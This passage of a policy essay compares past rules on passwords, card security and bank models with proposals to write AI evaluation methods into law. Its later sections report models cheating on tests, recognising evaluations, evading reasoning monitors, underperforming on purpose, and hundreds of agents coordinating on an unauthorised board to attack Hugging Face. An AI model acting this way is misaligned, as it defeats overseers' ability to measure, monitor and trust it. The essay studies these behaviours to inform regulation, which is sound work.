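Forced changes gave some protection, since the program failed on 59% of the accounts. The study had no comparison group without forced changes, so it could not test the common complaint that they lead people to choose weaker passwords. Even so, Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might be appropriate to abolish forced changes, perhaps in exchange for requiring much stronger passwords. That seems a fair conclusion, since the protection was only partial and forced changes inconvenienced every user.

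### Thirteen years to a correction

The data that Burr lacked came largely from criminals. In December 2009, for example, a hacker stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of social-network applications, and researchers could study the list once it leaked. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* now says that analyses of such leaks found less benefit from mixed characters than people had expected. Attackers know that someone who would have chosen "password" tends to choose "Password1!" instead.

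Official advice changed slowly. British government guidance moved away from the old rules in 2015, two years before NIST did, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues why the agency was telling the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*, they answered that it must be good advice because the Commission changed its own passwords every 60 days. When the agency's chief information officer asked for evidence against the practice, the most relevant study was the one from North Carolina, which was by then six years old.

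NIST rewrote its guidance in June 2017, 13 years after the original and seven years after that study. Under the new text, systems "should not" require periodic changes (quoted in von Stetten, 2025, *BSI Password Recommendation*). Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." Under the current version (NIST, 2025), systems "shall not" require periodic changes or mixed characters, where the earlier wording was "should not" for both. They must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen a password. NIST also recommends long passwords and a blocklist of common ones.

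Gerlitz, Häring and Smith surveyed 83 German companies for *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number* and found that many still required passwords to contain several types of character and to be changed regularly. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had dropped its advice on regular changes in 2020. For *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023), Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues surveyed companies three times after that. In the last survey, three years after the advice was dropped, 45% of the 80 respondents said their companies still forced regular changes. The respondents were recruited through the Office's own newsletter, so they were probably better informed than most, and the share among all companies may be higher.

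Some respondents thought regular password changes improved security, and others said outside parties still demanded them. One such demand came from the payment-card industry's security standard, which for years required a new password every 90 days. Its 2022 version requires this only where a password is the sole protection, and allows continuous checks of the account's security instead.

### What a payment-card audit checks

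Visa, Mastercard and other card companies merged their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. A council they set up now runs it. The standard applies mainly through contracts rather than law. A shop that wants to accept cards must comply, and the card companies can penalise its bank if it doesn't.

The standard has twelve main requirements, such as maintaining firewalls, encrypting stored card numbers, restricting access and keeping logs. These break down into more than 200 detailed ones. The largest merchants normally have a yearly on-site audit by a council-approved assessor, whom they choose and pay. Smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire.

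An assessor first identifies the systems that handle card data and those connected to them. The assessor then interviews staff, checks settings, inspects a sample of tills and servers, and reports whether the company meets each requirement. The audit excludes systems that the company has properly separated from the card data, so the company can save money by keeping the number of audited systems small.

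### Target's certificate

Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed its payment-card audit in September 2013, and intruders entered its network on 12 November. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack mostly from press reports and security firms' analyses, so some details may be wrong.

The intruders stole a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing. By 30 November they had put card-stealing software on most of Target's tills. When the intruders installed tools to move the data out, Target's monitoring software raised urgent alerts. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the software to delete such tools automatically. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

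The intruders took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

Two of the weaknesses would have been hard for the audit to catch. The standard required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network, but the contractors' billing system was not technically part of that network. A former manager said Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor. The other weakness was how staff responded to alerts. An assessor can confirm in September that a company has monitoring software and a procedure for reading its warnings, but cannot confirm that staff will act on a warning in November.

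Security specialists already knew that a company could pass a payment-card audit and still be insecure. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its audit in April 2008 and disclosed a theft of about 130 million card numbers in January 2009. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, wrote that Target was joining "a growing list" of companies breached within a year of passing.

The council had begun to address one of these problems before Target's case became public. A version of the standard published in November 2013 required companies to test whether the separation around their card data worked. The standard did not require multi-factor authentication for everyone entering the card-data systems until March 2025, more than 11 years after the attack.

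The most effective remedy for counterfeit card fraud may have been replacing the magnetic stripe with a chip. American cards stored fixed data on the stripe, so a thief who copied it could make a working duplicate. A chip creates a different code for each purchase. From October 2015, American merchants without chip readers were generally liable for counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen 87% at merchants that had upgraded. Some criminals moved to online fraud, but the drop suggests that the audits had been protecting a technology the industry should have replaced earlier.

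### Are certified companies safer anyway?

Defenders of the standard can reply that a few notorious failures are weak evidence about thousands of certified companies. They can also cite Verizon, which both audits companies and investigates breaches. It reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. It also found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

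If breaches were unrelated to compliance, and 71.4% of companies were non-compliant at any time, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be 0.714^10, or about 3%. Verizon had investigated far more than ten, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Hindsight is a likelier explanation. An investigator who knows that thieves got in will search until they find a lapse, and with 200 requirements there usually is one. If a company meets each requirement 99% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 200 at once only 13% of the time. Verizon also earns money from compliance work.

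A comparison of breach rates at certified companies and similar uncertified ones would be better evidence, but such figures are hard to find, partly because every company that takes cards is supposed to comply. Many of the standard's basic measures, such as encrypting stored card numbers, very probably help. But a certificate several months old is weak evidence that a company still has those measures in place.

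### Value at risk and its backtest

A bank's value at risk (VaR) is the loss it expects not to exceed on a given percentage of days, usually 99%. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, but the figure doesn't indicate how much more.

JPMorgan made VaR popular in 1994 by publishing its method for others to use. In 1996 the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. A bank with a lower VaR needed less capital, so banks had a reason to prefer optimistic models.

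To counter this, the committee introduced a backtest, which compares each day's VaR with the bank's gain or loss that day. Supervisors count the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the VaR, over 250 trading days (about a year). A sound model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions carry no penalty. If there are five to nine, supervisors look into the model and normally raise the capital requirement. If there are ten or more, they presume the model is faulty.

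A sound model can still fail by bad luck. If exceptions are independent, the chance of exactly *k* of them is

*P*(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions, the chances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A sound model therefore has a 10.8% chance of at least five exceptions. The same formula gives the chance of catching a bad model:

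| Days on which losses truly exceed the VaR | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 2.5 | 10.8% |
| 2% | 5 | 56.1% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87.2% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have would escape scrutiny 44% of the time. A threshold of four would catch more bad models but also flag about 24% of the sound ones.

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three other mathematicians described a deeper problem with VaR in a well-known criticism: it can make spreading risk look dangerous. Suppose each of two unrelated loans has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million on a given day. The 99% VaR of either loan alone is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the two together is $100 million, even though a bank that measured them separately could report no risk.

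### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held enormous positions in credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default). In January these positions helped push the whole bank above its VaR limit for several days. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. (The bank's internal limits used 95% of days instead of 99%.)

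Traders then increased the positions. On 10 May the bank returned to the old model and disclosed losses of about $2 billion. It also corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year, the losses had reached at least $6.2 billion.

The bank's inquiry found that staff had run the new model through spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the faulty formula gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR.

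Bank staff believed the old model exaggerated the risk, so they may have changed it partly in good faith. The new model didn't cause the trades to lose money, but it removed a warning when the bank had most reason to reduce the positions.

A backtest would have been a poor substitute for that warning. On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million, roughly six times the new VaR, but a backtest counts that day as one exception, the same as a loss one dollar above VaR.

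### Why Basel moved to expected shortfall

In May 2012, after the financial crisis had exposed the weakness of VaR in extreme markets, the Basel Committee proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The committee set the confidence level at 97.5%, so the average covers the worst 2.5% of days.

Suppose two portfolios each have 1,000 days of results, and each loses $10 million on 15 of its 25 worst days. On the other ten, portfolio A loses $12 million a day and portfolio B loses $200 million. Both have a 99% VaR of $10 million. The expected shortfall is $10.8 million for A and $86 million for B.

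Expected shortfall would not have protected JPMorgan from a faulty formula, because it relies on the same volatility estimates. It is also harder to backtest, since supervisors must judge the size of rare losses as well as their number. The committee therefore kept VaR for backtesting after it adopted expected shortfall for calculating capital.

The committee settled the new rules in January 2016, 20 years after it approved VaR models and 17 years after Artzner and his colleagues' paper. It planned to have them in force by 2019 but later postponed them. Canada and Japan applied them in 2024, and the European Union has delayed its version until 2027. The old measure lasted partly because banks had built their systems around it, and partly because any replacement would affect how much capital each bank had to hold.

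### SR 11-7: asking for challenge instead of a formula

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took a different approach with SR 11-7, their guidance on managing the risk that a bank's models are wrong or misused. It prescribed no formula, and its central demand was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get them fixed.

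SR 11-7 also described how to validate a model. Staff were to examine its logic and assumptions, compare its results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and document each one well enough for a newcomer to understand it.

JPMorgan's internal reviewers approved its new VaR model nine months after the guidance came out. They noticed that the model depended on manual spreadsheets but accepted a promise to automate the process, which the bank did not keep. They knew enough to challenge the model but apparently lacked the influence to stop it.

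Silicon Valley Bank had a similar failure before it collapsed in March 2023. Its models had shown that rising interest rates would hurt its earnings. According to the Federal Reserve's review, managers changed the models' assumptions in a way that made the risk look smaller instead of dealing with it.

Validation also appears to have become a routine exercise. Banks complained that long reviews delayed improvements to the software they use to detect money laundering, and in 2021 regulators issued a statement stressing that the guidance was not binding and that banks could apply it flexibly. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told small banks that it did not require them to validate every model each year. This suggests that many banks were following a fixed schedule where the guidance asked for judgement, and that examiners may have encouraged them, but it does not prove that the reviews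 lacked substance.

The best defence of SR 11-7 is that its main idea, effective challenge, did not become obsolete. Banks could apply it to machine-learning models that hardly any of them used in 2011, whereas the Basel Committee had to replace VaR. The guidance also led large banks to employ validators whose main job was to find faults in colleagues' models. The errors they corrected rarely became public, unlike the failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank. The defence is plausible but unproven, because systematic evidence that bank models improved is hard to find.

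On 17 April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, including the need for expertise, independence and influence. Most other changes give banks more freedom:

- It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- A bank may do little more than list and monitor models that it considers immaterial.
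- Simple spreadsheet arithmetic no longer counts as a model. JPMorgan's spreadsheets would probably still count, because they were part of a statistical model.
- Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revised guidance as principles-based and more flexible. The revision should reduce paperwork on trivial models, but it may also weaken validators, who can no longer tell a reluctant manager that examiners will criticise the bank for ignoring the guidance. JPMorgan's reviewers lacked influence even when the guidance was stricter.

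The new guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators avoided prescribing a method too early, but a bank that wants to use a chatbot to help assess loan applications must decide for itself how to test it and who has the authority to object.

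## AI evaluation methods that rules could fix too early

Unlike the American bank regulators, lawmakers who regulate AI models can't leave generative AI out of their rules, but they can choose whether to require particular tests by name. A test is ready to be required if competent people who repeat it get similar results, and if those results will still be meaningful when lawmakers next revise the rule. Developers and researchers published much evidence in 2025 and 2026 on how well the main methods meet these conditions.

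### Benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. To solve one, a model must change the project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had filtered out faulty problems from an earlier version. Developers soon quoted scores on it when they launched models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. The 82 problems make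 up 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

But the models had presumably seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, all of them could reproduce certain details word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

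OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and another by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both counts may be too low, because the reviewers examined only the 286 tasks an automated filter had flagged.

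The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass, which makes a pass as misleading as a failure. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation within the year, so a regulator who had followed it in February would have named a test that OpenAI then rejected. A benchmark can also stay in use out of habit, without any law. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still reported SWE-bench Verified in July, five months after the first audit.

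Keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026)). Few outsiders could have found the mistakes, because nearly all the problems are unpublished.

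The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, was also useful for only a short time. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Claude Fable 5 led with 88% on the corrected version in June 2026, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). In September the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the strongest models. That was 14 months after the launch, while the AI Office has promised to review the Code of Practice only every two years.

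These benchmarks measure coding and mathematical ability. Few tests of dangerous abilities appear to have had equally thorough public audits, so lawmakers have no good reason to assume those tests contain fewer errors.

### Autonomy and an invented 40-hour law

METR measures autonomy with a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. The measure appeals to lawmakers because it reduces autonomy to a single number in familiar units.

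METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

Testers must decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks once each, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the four attempts that involved cheating.

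Now suppose a law requires an outside audit and stronger security for every model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, a normal working week. METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol would lead to different legal outcomes:

| How testers score cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the invented law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
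| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

Any scoring rule the drafters specified for cheating would have drawbacks. If cheating counted as failure, a model that cheated more could stay below the threshold, and its developer would have less reason to train it not to cheat. If cheating counted as success, a bug in the test environment could push a model over the threshold. When METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, it was left with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The law would also have to define how testers detect cheating, and METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

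METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It had already said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the hypothetical law would set its threshold in the unreliable range. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) agrees, placing the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's judgement seems sensible, but a law can't easily express a judgement like this as a number of hours.

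### Uplift studies

A randomised uplift study is the AI evaluation method closest to the drug trials that the FDA made routine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked on their own on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled the process of making one.

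The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised a second analysis that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also tended to get further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

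The trial was well designed, with independent random assignment, a main measure chosen in advance and assessors who did not know which group a sample came from. Its result was still uncertain because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

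The models tested are also out of date. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, and comparable laboratory trials with 2026 models are hard to find.

Another study published that month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. Among novices solving biology problems on a computer, those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two results are compatible, since answering a difficult question is different from keeping cells alive. But a company that could choose between the two designs could probably predict which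 one would make its model look safer.

The wording of a legal test could make matters worse. Suppose a law let a company release a model unless an uplift study found a "statistically significant" effect. In a trial with ten people per group, one person might succeed without the model and four with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 15% of the time, so this fourfold increase would not count as significant by the usual 5% standard. The company would therefore have a reason to run the smallest study the law allowed.

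*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for a yes-or-no answer. That is good advice for researchers, but a regulator deciding whether safeguards are adequate eventually needs a yes-or-no answer.

The field also lacks agreed methods. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including one with 100 participants and one with eight. The studies' statistical methods range from formal tests to none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes guidelines because researchers have hardly any established standards for such trials.

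Anthropic has partly avoided the problem by assuming that a model is dangerous when it can't be sure. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the company says it is hard to know with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applies the safeguards for that level of capability anyway, and says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. A law requiring a trial for each of these models would add cost without changing the safeguards.

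### Tests that models recognise

Developers also test how models behave, for instance whether they deceive users or sabotage work. These tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way in real use, and it may not if it detects that it is being tested.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of conversations from an automated audit. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic added that the model did not always voice this awareness, so counting suspicious remarks understates how often the model was aware of being tested. OpenAI lists awareness of testing among the limitations of its alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra.

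Researchers can sometimes measure how much this matters by suppressing a model's internal signals that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to the company's system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Because the rise was modest, it suggests the ordinary tests still had some value for that model.

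A legal limit on misbehaviour in tests could reward models for recognising tests rather than for behaving safely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.4%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure 0.1%. With a legal limit of 0.5%, the first model would fail and the second would pass, although both are equally dangerous in use.

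One response is to build tests from real work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but only the company has the data to build such tests.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Testers also read models' written reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said reading it was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

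The method depends on models writing down their actual reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used in only about a quarter of cases. The same year, researchers, including several from OpenAI, called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks security rules less often than its predecessor. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods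 beyond reading the model's reasoning.

Changes in model design could weaken the method further. Fortune reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", in which a model passes information through the same layers several times and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts feared that other companies would adopt the same design.

A badly worded rule could destroy the evidence the method relies on. In another experiment from 2025, OpenAI penalised a model during training for writing down its plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. If a regulator judged models by how many bad intentions appeared in their reasoning, developers would have an incentive to train them this way. METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI does not normally train against the written reasoning, and a rule about this practice would be better than one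 about the number of bad intentions.

### How a weak method could become fixed

A reporting form could make the coding benchmark SWE-bench compulsory in practice, even if no law names it. If a regulator's template has a box for a particular score, companies will fill it in for as long as the box exists, because leaving it empty invites questions. The AI Office's contractors are due to design a standard reporting template, so the choice between asking for a "SWE-bench score" and asking for the "coding benchmark used, with reasons" may come up soon.

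Formal standards are slower to write and correct. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the lack of standards was one reason the EU postponed the legal duties for those systems. The duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

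If the drafters had named a coding benchmark when they started, they would probably have chosen HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises that OpenAI published in 2021, because SWE-bench did not yet exist. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so one that kept using an outdated test from the standard would be in a safer legal position than one that switched to a better test and had to defend the choice.

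Auditors could have a similar effect. California's AB 1405 directs them to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and a well-known benchmark is easier to defend than a new one. An audit firm also saves money by using the same checklist for every client. This is still a prediction, because the first compulsory AI audits are more than a year away. However, password rules lasted for years partly because outside parties kept asking for them.

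Rules can also lock in an outdated idea of what needs testing. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is designed for systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility between the companies involved. AI agents fit this description poorly. For example, Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop, and the shop lost money. An improved version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Tests in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

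Agents can also affect one another. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. A developer could fully comply with a rule that requires testing one model at a time and still miss such behaviour.

### The case for an imperfect test

Defenders of named tests can reply that companies often do very little when the choice is left to them. Five of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison reported nothing about elicitation. A flawed common test would at least produce a result for every company, and regulators could improve it later, as they did with crash-test dummies.

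A common test would also make results easier to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

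FrontierMath offers some support for the view that a flawed test can still show which model is better if its errors affect every model equally. According to Digital Applied, correcting the benchmark's errors raised scores across the board but left the rankings largely unchanged.

Many of the faults affect models unequally. One model may have seen more of the answers in training, cheat more often or be better at recognising tests. A flawed benchmark also does more damage to a legal threshold than to a ranking, because a threshold depends on the score itself. The argument therefore supports asking every developer to run some common tests and publish the results, as long as a good score doesn't excuse the developer from other testing. It gives much weaker support to a pass mark.

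### What rules could safely fix now

Rules could already require developers to report how they ran a test, how uncertain the result is and how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, since these requirements don't depend on which test turns out to be best.

Current practice could be much better. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need, such as the prompt format or the model's output length limit. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

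Reporting evaluation settings takes little effort. Epoch, for instance, publishes its full FrontierMath prompt and states that a model may use up to a million tokens, can run Python code and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, because computing infrastructure may affect scores.

Researchers have already designed suitable formats. STREAM sets out what a report on an AI evaluation should contain, with a focus on chemical and biological risks, and Eval Factsheets and Audit Cards cover related ground. The difficulty is getting people to use them. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have historically been slow to adopt forms and checklists, which duplicate work they already do for system cards. Their own tool therefore collects much of the information automatically and accepts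 incomplete records. A legal duty could supply the missing motive, and lawmakers would not have to decide which test is right:

| Method | What a rule could require developers to report now | What it is too early to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, prompt, tools, number of attempts, confidence interval, checks for leaked answers | The benchmark itself, or a pass mark |
| Time horizon | The result under each way of scoring cheating, and how testers detected it | A threshold in hours |
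| Uplift study | Sample size, model versions, main measure chosen in advance, smallest effect the study could reliably detect | A measured uplift that counts as safe |
| Behaviour test | How often the model appeared to recognise the test, and how testers checked | A maximum rate of misbehaviour |
| Reading the reasoning | Whether training penalised what the model wrote, and how much planted misbehaviour the monitors caught | Clean reasoning as proof of safety |

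A rule could also require reports on outside evaluations to state who had the power to block publication. METR already did this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions.

Reporting requirements can become outdated too. "Number of attempts" is clear when one model answers one question, but much less clear when 1,200 agents share their discoveries. Still, an outdated reporting requirement wastes some of an engineer's time, which is less serious than an outdated threshold that could exempt a dangerous model from the safeguards it needs.

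## Rules that prescribe a method, an outcome or the state of the art

A regulator that has no reliable test to specify can still require companies to write a plan for controlling a risk and follow it. Scholars call this management-based regulation. Much of the EU Code of Practice and parts of the American state laws work this way.

### Making companies write their own rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. Method-prescriptive rules target what the company does, and outcome-based rules target the results. Management-based rules target the company's planning. The company must identify hazards and choose its own controls, and it must usually keep records for inspectors.

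American meat and poultry plants have followed such a rule, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), since the late 1990s. A plant lists what could contaminate its food at each step, finds the points where it can control the danger, and sets a limit for each point. A plant that cooks chicken might choose the oven as one such point and set a minimum temperature for the inside of the meat. If a batch falls short, the plant must find the cause and keep unsafe food off the market.

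Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits problems where the regulator can't cheaply measure results and companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one prescribed method to work. Advanced AI fits this description well. The AI Office also has an advantage over most regulators that use this approach, because it supervises few developers of the most advanced models, whereas the American rule on preventing chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites.

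After HACCP began, the share of samples containing Salmonella fell by 10 to 60%, depending on the type of meat. This is encouraging, but the government also set enforceable Salmonella limits, so the fall cannot all be attributed to planning. Damage claims from chemical accidents fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first planning rule dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

When the Agriculture Department closely examined 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors were in the plants continuously but could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good, and Harrow AI would pass that kind of inspection.

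Forcing companies to carry out their plans can also discourage them from planning. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a safety study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is then worth $100,000 to the company on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator makes the company fix for $2 million, the study's average value falls to −$100,000, and the company would rather skip the study even if it were free.

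Massachusetts avoided this problem by requiring factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry them out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had planned. Unlike factories, AI developers can rarely expect such plans to save them money, so AI laws probably need to make developers both write plans and carry them out.

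### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Somebody still has to check the results under outcome-based rules. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed prescriptions with a code on how buildings should perform, which took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government hoped to encourage innovation and efficiency.

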